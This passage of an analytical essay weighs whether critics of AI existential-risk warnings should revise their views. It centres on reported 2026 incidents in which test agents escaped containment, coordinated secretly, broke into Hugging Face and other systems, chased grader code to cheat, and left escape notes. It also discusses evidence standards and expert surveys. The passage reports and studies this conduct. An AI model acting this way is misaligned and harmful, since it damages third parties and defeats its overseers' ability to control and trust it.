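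These figures make it unlikely that the warnings quickly deprived the critics of funding. But they can't show what the critics would have received without the warnings, and foundations may take more than a year to change their priorities. Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, but at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The organisers said countries could handle other harms through their own laws and existing international talks. A proper test of the distraction claim would check whether governments then did so, by comparing how regulators and legislators divided their time before and after 2023.

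## Did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 move the line?

Before the summer of 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI had to rely on laboratory tests and thought experiments. Then OpenAI admitted that agents it was testing had broken into another company. Critics could treat this as the first real case of something they had called speculative, or as another case of a company mishandling a faulty product. Most of those who commented chose the second, which let them condemn the break-in without changing their minds about AI takeover.

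### What happened in July

In early July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, running many copies as agents in isolated environments with some of the usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. The company attributes most of this to an unreleased research model.

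The attack on Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell works, began on 11 July. The company announced it on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI then brought in the non-profits METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. On 26 August they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

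OpenAI initially said that the models were trying to cheat on their test. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that METR and Redwood found the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of the attackers were after the source code of the software that would grade them. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July. The attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside that period, so the team did not assess it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI to analyse the records.

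CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describe several other cases that came out soon afterward.

| Company | What its agents got into | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face reported an attack, and OpenAI identified itself five days later |
| OpenAI | Its own research systems | OpenAI's technical report |
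| OpenAI | A German wiki, from May, where agents left about 18,000 messages | Outside researchers found the messages |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a library of code that many programmers use | Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI then confirmed it |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations, in four cases | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Meta | One outside company | Meta disclosed it |

The researchers say the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, while OpenAI calls their actions "benign". In September the company disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

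The July attack was a loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions and OpenAI failed to stop them for days. It was not a takeover, because the agents kept no power afterwards, and OpenAI says it has encrypted the research model and put it in storage. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, nonetheless wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. That percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring it. But she had good reason to worry whatever the number, because later agents might cover their tracks better and companies might keep quiet about what they found.

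### Gebru and the Cookie Monster

Many people learned about the incident from a blog post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which described the agents as a series of secret "civilizations". In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) complains that he compared one agent to Alexander the Great and described the shutdown of others as a form of death. She thinks this language distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI.

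Gebru's best-known comment on the affair was a joking reply to somebody on X who had asked her to debunk a widely praised account of the incident. She said she hadn't spent decades on research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". The Nation doesn't name the account, but describes it as popular and overly humanising, which fits Patel's.

She was answering a question about Patel's account, so her remark doesn't necessarily deny that anything serious happened. Others who accept the facts were just as harsh about his account. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called it "dangerously misleading", but also said that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must greatly improve how they test and isolate AI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with Seth and compared Patel's post to good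 food blended with dog excrement, an image borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

Seth described what the agents had done before he objected to the language. Gebru joked without describing it, so her readers had to guess whether she thought the break-in was fictional or only the civilisations were.

### Was it a security failure?

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, made the fullest case that ordinary failings caused real harm. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick 2026), published a week after OpenAI's admission, she writes that "the models didn't escape because they're gods" but because somebody left the door open. She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure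 with the safeties turned off".

Klonick is mainly concerned with what governments do next. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a law that would let the government switch off a dangerous model, which treats the machine's power as the problem. Klonick would rather have mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies test their models, security standards for those tests, and clear liability for harm to outsiders. She points out that most existing and proposed rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. NPR found a similar gap in California, where companies must report "critical" AI incidents but OpenAI's did not meet the threshold.

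Klonick also concedes more than most people on her side. She says safety researchers "can plausibly claim vindication" because they had warned for years that an agent could get out and attack a real third party, a warning AI enthusiasts had dismissed as speculative.

The journalist Eoin Higgins concedes less. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames the panic on commentators who repeated what the industry told them. He is right that METR's report deserves caution, because it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage.

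But Higgins also says that the agents were coordinating on OpenAI's instructions, which the published accounts contradict. METR and Redwood found that the agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, and OpenAI says that the channels were unauthorised. OpenAI may have an interest in making its models sound cunning, as Higgins might reply, but the admission also makes its controls look worse, and the outside investigators had no such interest.

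There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* that OpenAI's engineers "made some mistakes". He wants the law to require companies to disclose such attacks.

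Carelessness doesn't explain everything, though. A spreadsheet program tested in a badly secured environment won't break into another company. Weak security mattered because these systems kept looking for ways to reach a goal, including ways their operators had not allowed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They include the METR and Redwood investigators, who were already worried about AI takeover, so one might expect them to say this. But if they are right, a company that relies on containment has to make it work every time.

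Higgins's explanation would also fit a much worse incident, because whenever an agent escapes, one can truthfully say that the company had not restricted it well enough. Klonick's remedies, such as an auditor who checks security, avoid this problem because they would help whether the main danger is a negligent company or a persistent machine.

### The case for moving the line

Two journalists argued that critics had to change their minds. Casey Newton did so in late July in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his newsletter Platformer. In the column, he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic and describes the replies he got on Bluesky after posting about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints.

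Newton sorts the dismissals into three kinds. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. Some said there was nothing to worry about because a statistical system has no intentions. Others said the model wasn't sentient and had only learned from hacker stories and science fiction.

He thinks the last explanation may well be correct but isn't reassuring. If models attack servers because they have read stories about attacking servers, developers have an unsolved problem in their training data. He also says that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care whether the thief is sentient. He replies to the point about intentions that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. The critics are more deeply divided on this question than he suggests.

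These are good answers, but Newton was mostly answering pseudonymous strangers. He quotes none of the well-known AI ethics critics, so his column is evidence of a mood on Bluesky rather than of what Bender or Whittaker thinks. "Denialism" is also too broad. He lists job loss, surveillance, repression and autonomous weapons among the dangers people would rather not think about, but critics were campaigning against several of these long before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

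In The Nation on 14 September, David Futrelle urged the political left to take the break-ins seriously. He had expected progressive critics to amplify the alarm, and was surprised that so many "simply shrugged the reports off". His most practical argument is that people can worry about the break-ins without believing in rogue machines, because a criminal or a hostile government could direct a similar swarm at government websites or at the equipment that controls water treatment.

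Most critics could accept that argument without changing their views much. Futrelle is describing misuse by a human attacker, and he adds that the hacks show the engineers are nowhere near competent enough to handle the problems they have created. Klonick says much the same. Futrelle is mainly asking critics to stop treating every warning from inside the industry as an advertisement.

### Are the warnings marketing?

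Bender made this charge before the incident. In a 2023 Mastodon thread quoted by The Nation, she wrote that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", because saying that software could take over the world implies that it is amazing. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling". PBS reports a related complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that companies such as Anthropic make gloomy claims to shape the rules for their own industry.

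The marketing charge explains OpenAI's account of the incident fairly well. Klonick notes that the company's first announcement described models so capable that they got out, and hardly mentioned negligence. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected partners access to its models for cyber defence, which made the victim a user of the product. Two weeks later, at the Black Hat security conference, an OpenAI engineer called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security". Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them.

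The timeline contradicts the idea that OpenAI staged the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked through the Black Hat presentation and found that OpenAI learned it was the attacker only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. The German wiki is even harder to explain as publicity, because the researchers who found it say that OpenAI appeared to know about the activity and never disclosed it.

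The charge doesn't fit the autumn's resignations either. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that AI was improving fast while nobody yet knew how to control it safely. Within days, a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving to join METR, and gave similar warnings. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to help limit the speed of development, even though a slowdown would probably cost many of them money.

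Big Technology, an industry newsletter, points out that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. This is a fair reason to treat their claims with some care, but someone who builds a career on attacking Anthropic isn't marketing the company. The newsletter also describes AI researchers' percentage estimates of extinction risk as guesswork and, for now, science fiction. One can therefore reject both the marketing charge and the forecasts it was meant to discredit.

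Bender's version of the charge may still hold despite Coxon, because Bender wrote about the effects of doom talk as well as the motives for it. Somebody who despises a company may still make its product sound powerful. But there isn't much evidence either way on whether warnings attract customers and investors. Futrelle observes that years of alarming talk from executives haven't visibly hurt the leading companies with investors, and haven't clearly helped them. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. That looks bad for a marketing campaign, although investors can be eager while the public is worried, and nobody knows how much of the change is due to talk of extinction.

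The planned stock market listings ought to be a better test. In mid-September The Nation expected Anthropic to go public in October at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and OpenAI to follow in 2027 at $1 trillion. Big Technology predicted that the warnings would make a listing harder, because politicians would respond with hearings and pauses. Gebru, by contrast, said in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a podcast interview from 5 November, that the companies had been amplifying their rhetoric with the listings and defence contracts in mind, and were now using it "as an excuse not to IPO".

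Both claims could be true. A company may talk up its product before selling shares, then find little demand and look for a respectable reason to wait. But if a warning counts as marketing when a listing is coming and as an excuse when it isn't, neither outcome can count against the charge. Gebru would need separate evidence that the companies wanted to delay, such as weak finances or a lack of buyers.

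She also told Duran a story that doesn't fit well with a purely commercial explanation. In 2015, years before AI companies were selling chatbots or preparing to go public, she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every single human, whereas AI could.

In the same interview, Gebru gives a better explanation, based more on control than on sales. She hears the executives' warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people run it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. This explains why people who fear the technology keep building it, which puzzles many outsiders. It also fits the remedies they propose. Futrelle notes that most of the measures in Dario Amodei's September essay on AI risk would be voluntary. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*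 that AI executives joined President Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards. A warning of catastrophe deserves suspicion when the people giving it then promise to police themselves. That suspicion is misplaced for Coxon, who no longer works for any of these companies, and for MIRI, which wants governments to halt the technology altogether.

### What the critics said afterwards

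None of the prominent AI ethics critics who spoke publicly about AI agents in the months after the break-ins took back what they had said about takeover. On 3 September, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute explained the hack on Amanpour and Company (2026), and later that month she was still dismissing talk of extinction.

Gebru's statements from the autumn are consistent with each other. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, a Democracy Now! interview from 1 October 2026, she said that executives should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but instead market them as superintelligent. She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. An agent that breaks into another company fits this view easily, as a faulty product with a liable maker. In November she described telling journalists that magical machine gods don't exist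 and being asked how she knows. She thinks the people who claim such a thing is coming should have to prove it. That is reasonable, but people can be alarmed by what happened in July without believing in a machine god.

Around the start of December, Gebru told CNN that presenting AI mainly as a matter of national security doesn't help society. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* paraphrases her as saying that talk of hypothetical future autonomous machines pushes discrimination and the concentration of power into the background. If the paraphrase is accurate, her claim is out of date in one respect, because autonomous agents had already damaged several organisations by then, though a takeover is still hypothetical.

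Meredith Whittaker had less to revise, because she was already warning about agents before the break-ins. In a debate published in November, Open to Debate's *Transcript*, she said that by installing agents for convenience we are "eating the seed corn of our cybersecurity". She meant access that users grant willingly, whereas OpenAI's agents took access nobody had given them. Her opponent, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, replied that an agent can also protect privacy, for instance by removing a person's details from data brokers' lists after a six-word request. He thinks we will improve these products by using them.

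Bender's most detailed remarks on agents come from her May podcast with Hanna, before the break-ins were public, so they show what she expected rather than how she reacted. Hanna's point there, about how much control people hand over, fits the break-ins well, because OpenAI had left powerful systems running with too little supervision. Bender's phrase "random actions" is harder to reconcile with 700 agents that shared their discoveries, divided up the work and converged on the same target, whether or not any of them understood what it was doing.

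## Does the line follow the evidence and a known path to harm?

When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Tim Miller, who co-directed the Centre of AI and Digital Ethics at the University of Melbourne, said it was "ridiculous" to rank AI with pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. "We've seen pandemics happen, climate change is happening right now," he told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and some countries already have nuclear weapons. By contrast, he called a superintelligent agent that decides to destroy humanity "speculative".

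If critics follow the evidence in this way, they should accept a future harm only once early cases are on record, and they should change their minds as new cases appear. Predictions of more harm from automated welfare decisions easily meet this standard because of Australia's Robodebt scandal. From 2015, the government used a crude income-averaging formula to demand repayment of welfare money, and it sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people.

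Not all of Miller's own examples meet this standard, though. Nobody has seen a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. He included nuclear war because the weapons are ready and it could happen tomorrow. That is a different standard, under which a harm counts if existing people could cause it with existing tools, even if they never have.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who had signed the extinction statement, told the same magazine that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that nobody regulated it. He wanted governments to monitor AI for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computers, deceiving and persuading people, and making complex plans. On this approach, what a system can do can count as evidence, along with the harm it has done. Documented abilities have grown much faster than documented catastrophes, so the two sides can look at the same three years and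 disagree about how much has changed.

### The record then and now

The table compares what people knew when critics took a position with what they knew by late 2026.

| Risk | Critics' position | Record at the time | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Campaigners accepted it in 2012–2015; Buolamwini backed a ban in 2023 | In 2012–2015, no weapon that campaigners considered fully autonomous | Reported use in Libya and Ukraine, with few details confirmed |
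| Mass surveillance | Accepted from about 2018 | Biased face analysis and, by 2019, mass detention in Xinjiang | Wrongful arrests and wider use by police and border officers; no fully automated police state |
| Biological misuse | Called hypothetical, or a future risk, in 2024 | Small planning studies that found no clear uplift | An inconclusive laboratory trial, large gains on computer tasks, and some risky use by experts; no known attack |
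| Takeover | Rejected in 2023 | Thought experiments, and simple programs that exploited their scoring rules | Agents that broke into companies; none kept power |
| Extinction | Rejected or given low priority in 2023 | No case | No case, and nobody could ever record one |

The evidence standard fits surveillance best, because critics had documented cases almost from the start. It also fits Peppin and colleagues' careful position on biological weapons, since later studies can count against that position, but it fits Khlaaf and her co-authors' dismissal of the subject less well.

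It is too easy to reject extinction risks by this standard, because human extinction has never happened. The lack of a past case therefore can't show which of these risks are real. We can study smaller versions, such as ordinary pandemics and small asteroid impacts, but people then have to agree on what counts as a smaller version of an AI catastrophe.

That disagreement now affects how people interpret the evidence on takeover. The Indian Express asked in September how far the summer's incidents support the claim that AI may become uncontrollable. The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report that month. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel defined loss of control fairly modestly, as a practical threshold that a system crosses when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop it.

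By that definition, critics who follow the evidence should now accept that loss of control has happened, though they can still say that takeover hasn't. Gebru's description of faulty, unreliable systems is compatible with this. Bender's forecast that superintelligence is "never gonna happen" isn't based on the record, because past events can't show that nobody will ever build something.

### A ban on weapons that did not exist

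The standard fails most clearly for autonomous weapons between 2012 and 2015. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic (IHRC) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Global Issues' *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012) quotes Human Rights Watch as saying many experts expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years. A year later, Human Rights Watch and IHRC told diplomats in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that the weapons "do not yet exist".

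In November 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* repeated that the weapons didn't exist but put them "years, not decades" away, pointing to early versions and military planning documents. Three years earlier, the expected wait had been decades, but the demand for a ban was the same. The campaigners' position therefore can't have depended much on when they thought the weapons would arrive.

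They defended acting early with the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay when serious harm is likely enough. Safety researchers make a similar argument about superintelligence. The campaigners also had a precedent. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in war. The Red Cross had warned them that such lasers were about to be mass-produced and would each cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch says that nobody, including countries outside the ban, has used them in armed conflict since.

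The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can ban a weapon without waiting for victims, but in 1995 those lasers were much closer to battlefield use than autonomous weapons seemed in 2012. Even if nobody uses blinding lasers, it is hard to tell whether the ban stopped armies or whether they didn't want the lasers much.

Most of the critics in this debate can answer the charge of inconsistency because they were responding to existing developments. Google's staff protested in 2018, after the military had begun using AI to analyse drone footage, and Buolamwini backed a ban two years after the UN report on Libya. The campaign's founders can't use that defence, and neither can Barbara Grosz and Francesca Rossi, who signed the 2015 letter. But apart from their moral objections, they knew enough about armies, budgets and components to describe how the weapons would come about.

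### Three ways to shut down a hospital network

This suggests a second explanation of where critics draw the line. They may accept a harm when existing people or organisations, with known motives and tools, could cause it step by step. Calo's complaint that he saw "no obvious path" to extinction fits this explanation, as does the checkpoints argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine.

A hospital network shutdown shows how the standard works, because one has already happened. In March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, somebody in Ireland's health service opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email. Criminals spent about eight weeks moving through the network before they encrypted its files. The service switched off all its computers to contain the attack, and hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper.

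Suppose something similar happens in 2027. A government might have ordered the attack, a criminal might have used an AI tool, or an AI agent might have broken in without being asked. Nobody seems to have put this example to the critics, so the last column is an inference from what they have said about similar cases.

| Who starts it | Steps with a precedent | Step in doubt | Critics' likely view |
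|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Military hackers write malicious software, release it and disrupt hospitals | Whether AI is needed at all | They accept it |
| A criminal with an AI tool | The criminal finds a victim, gets in, locks the files and demands money | How much AI adds to what criminals could do before | They accept it, but dispute the size of AI's contribution |
| An AI agent, unasked | The agent gets a hard task, evades its limits and enters another organisation's computers | Why it does so, and whether it could keep control afterwards | They accept the break-in and reject a lasting takeover |

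The most familiar path to harm is through governments. According to the American and British governments, Russia's military released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine, in June 2017. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disrupted a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Anyone who worries about how armies already use AI, as Khlaaf and Whittaker do, has no reason to call a similar attack science fiction.

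Criminals have started to use AI as well. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and to demand money from them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI in this way. A sceptic would ask how much the AI helped, because the Irish attackers succeeded without it. That doubt affects how much a government should restrict AI models, but the attack is just as plausible and hospitals need good backups either way.

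Until recently, the path from AI agents to serious harm was missing a step. In 2023 a critic could reasonably say that chatbots don't break into anything, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in Fortune that this was the first cyberattack that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed". The agents weren't trying to disable Hugging Face, and a similar swarm probably wouldn't try to disable a hospital. But the Irish health service shut down its own network because it had found intruders, so an agent that broke in only to look for a file could still close hospitals.

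Critics mostly accept that AI agents already pose risks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) treats the summer's incidents as real but objects that the word "rogue" hides the important issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, likewise says that the systems still pose risks. In the later, doubtful steps, the agents would have to spread to other networks, survive attempts to remove them and keep power over people who want it back. Nobody has seen those steps, and the Noema writers think people would intervene long before the last one.

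Developers also don't always know why an agent misbehaves, which leaves a gap earlier in the path to harm. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. This happened after a reset of the agent's context, the text it was working from. OpenAI thinks the cause may lie in how it trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but says it is uncertain. A hospital that let such an agent handle its letters could describe what might go wrong quite well and still have no idea when it would happen.

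The mechanism standard fits the five risks better than the evidence standard. It explains why campaigners accepted the risk of autonomous weapons before any existed, since armies had the money and engineers had most of the parts. It also explains the disagreement about biological weapons, where critics doubt one step, that a beginner could do the laboratory work. Someone applying it can accept that faulty nuclear software could kill millions but reject extinction, because the path from millions of deaths to everyone's death is much less clear.

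One weakness of requiring a known path to harm is that people can always ask for more detail. The film *Slaughterbots* set out its steps clearly, and Paul Scharre still found several of them unlikely. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, because each added step makes the story easier to picture but less probable.

When critics ask for a known path to harm, safety researchers often answer with an example from chess. An amateur playing a leading chess program can be almost certain of losing without being able to say how. If a superintelligence were that much better than humans at strategy, our failure to predict its moves would not be evidence that we were safe. This reply works if such a machine exists. But we know the chess program will win because it has beaten amateurs many times, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so the analogy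 assumes the ability that critics want someone to demonstrate.

### Must the evidence come first?

People who agree that a risk is unproven can still disagree about whether governments should wait for more evidence before acting. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may commit themselves to rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

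Narayanan and Kapoor made the most explicit case for demanding evidence in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People who forecast extinction by AI have no past cases to count, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no reliable theory to use instead. They therefore call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

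They illustrate this with a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

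Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't simply trust whichever forecaster has the better record. In their example, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%, so the second badly overestimates anything with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for giving high probabilities to what then happens, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be reasonably sure of telling them apart.

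That number depends heavily on the setup of their example. The two forecasters predict different events, and only about one event in a hundred is rare enough for the difference between them to matter. If both answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true chances spread evenly between zero and 1%, the cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen and only about five would, which would usually be enough to reveal the error. But their more basic point still holds, because skill at predicting ordinary rare events may be very weak evidence of skill at predicting the end of humanity.

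They concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful, but they still put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader pointed out beneath the essay that this is a confident claim about something they say nobody can estimate.

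In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to restricting people before any harm has occurred. A ban on autonomous weapons in 2013 would have done that. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so they haven't contradicted themselves, but a critic who supports that ban would need a further argument to use their objection against safety researchers.

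*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest reply. They agree that evidence is indispensable but think that a very high standard of evidence makes it harder to get any. AI companies decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Stopping a model from insulting a group of people is fairly simple, but detecting subtler prejudice in the words it associates with them is much harder.

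Their argument about unprecedented harms is the most relevant to takeover. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Challenger is a good example of false confidence but a weaker example of a disaster without prior evidence, because managers ignored evidence they had. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, and some argued against the launch the night before.

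Much the same is true of tobacco, which Casper and colleagues use to show how companies ask for more research to delay regulation. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, but the industry disputed it. The example shows the danger of dismissing a body of evidence because it isn't conclusive, but it is less relevant to dangers for which there is hardly any evidence.

The tobacco comparison should worry AI ethics critics most, since opponents can use the demand for evidence against them too. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, as saying there "hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, which is one of the best-documented harms on the critics' list. They also found that five of the 17 researchers who wrote a call for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose, although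 this doesn't show that the call was wrong. Narayanan was another of the 17.

The ozone layer gives these critics a stronger case. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out how the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, though nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Governments were right to act on a known path to harm without waiting for the harm itself. But the hole was far worse than the models had predicted, because they left out chemical reactions on ice clouds. A known path can therefore justify acting early and still mislead us about how bad the harm will be. AI takeover has no equivalent of the 1974 chemistry, which may be the best reason to treat the two cases differently.

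Casper and colleagues' practical proposal avoids much of this dispute by separating rules about what companies may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a model, from rules about how companies work, such as a duty to keep records. Thin evidence may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce record-keeping sooner, because governments will learn from the records whether the danger is real. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

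This partly answers Khlaaf and colleagues' complaint about Biden's computing thresholds. Those thresholds only triggered a duty to report, so a company wrongly covered by them would just have had to file some unnecessary paperwork. But it doesn't answer their other complaint, that the rules left out military AI.

California has moved towards the middle of this argument. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) restated the evidence dilemma, including the warning that waiting could make it impossible to limit the damage, and recommended rules that would generate evidence. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

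The Hugging Face incident fell outside such rules, and Toner points out that the public knows about it only because two companies chose to disclose it. In The Nation, David Futrelle compares the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, because if you see one, you can usually assume there are more. He may be right, but we can't know without compulsory reporting, and critics who insist on evidence have a particularly strong reason to want it.

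Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, some scholars on the social-harms side would put the burden of proof on those promoting AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, found that official reports tend to treat AI as inevitable and rarely consider slowing or refusing it. It describes the precautionary principle as an alternative, under which promoters would have to show evidence of benefits that justify spreading AI. Applied consistently, the principle would also require a company building a much more capable agent to show that it can control the agent, even if nobody could say how likely a takeover was. Critics who favor the principle for face recognition would need a reason to reject it for such agents.

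### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubts?

Safety researchers sometimes suspect that sceptics haven't met their arguments. Field (2025) tested this with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, at most ten people, were safety researchers.

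Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for the power-seeking in step 3 of the takeover argument. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents also rated nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the tool cluster tended to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks.

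People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

His data support this explanation only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, and part of the correlation could come from a few safety researchers who know the terms because of their jobs. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts: three warnings about AI or other technology and one ordinary news article. Opinions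 barely changed, and he couldn't show that any text had made a difference. That counts somewhat against his explanation, although reading a short text gives people much less knowledge than they would need to know a field.

The most useful result for understanding the critics may be that some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, and it matches the position that a danger is possible but overrated. Surveys that measure only probability estimates, or only whether people are worried, would miss this position.

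In a much larger survey, a team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that for most of them it wasn't an existential threat. But someone who worries most about misinformation can still think that a takeover is possible.

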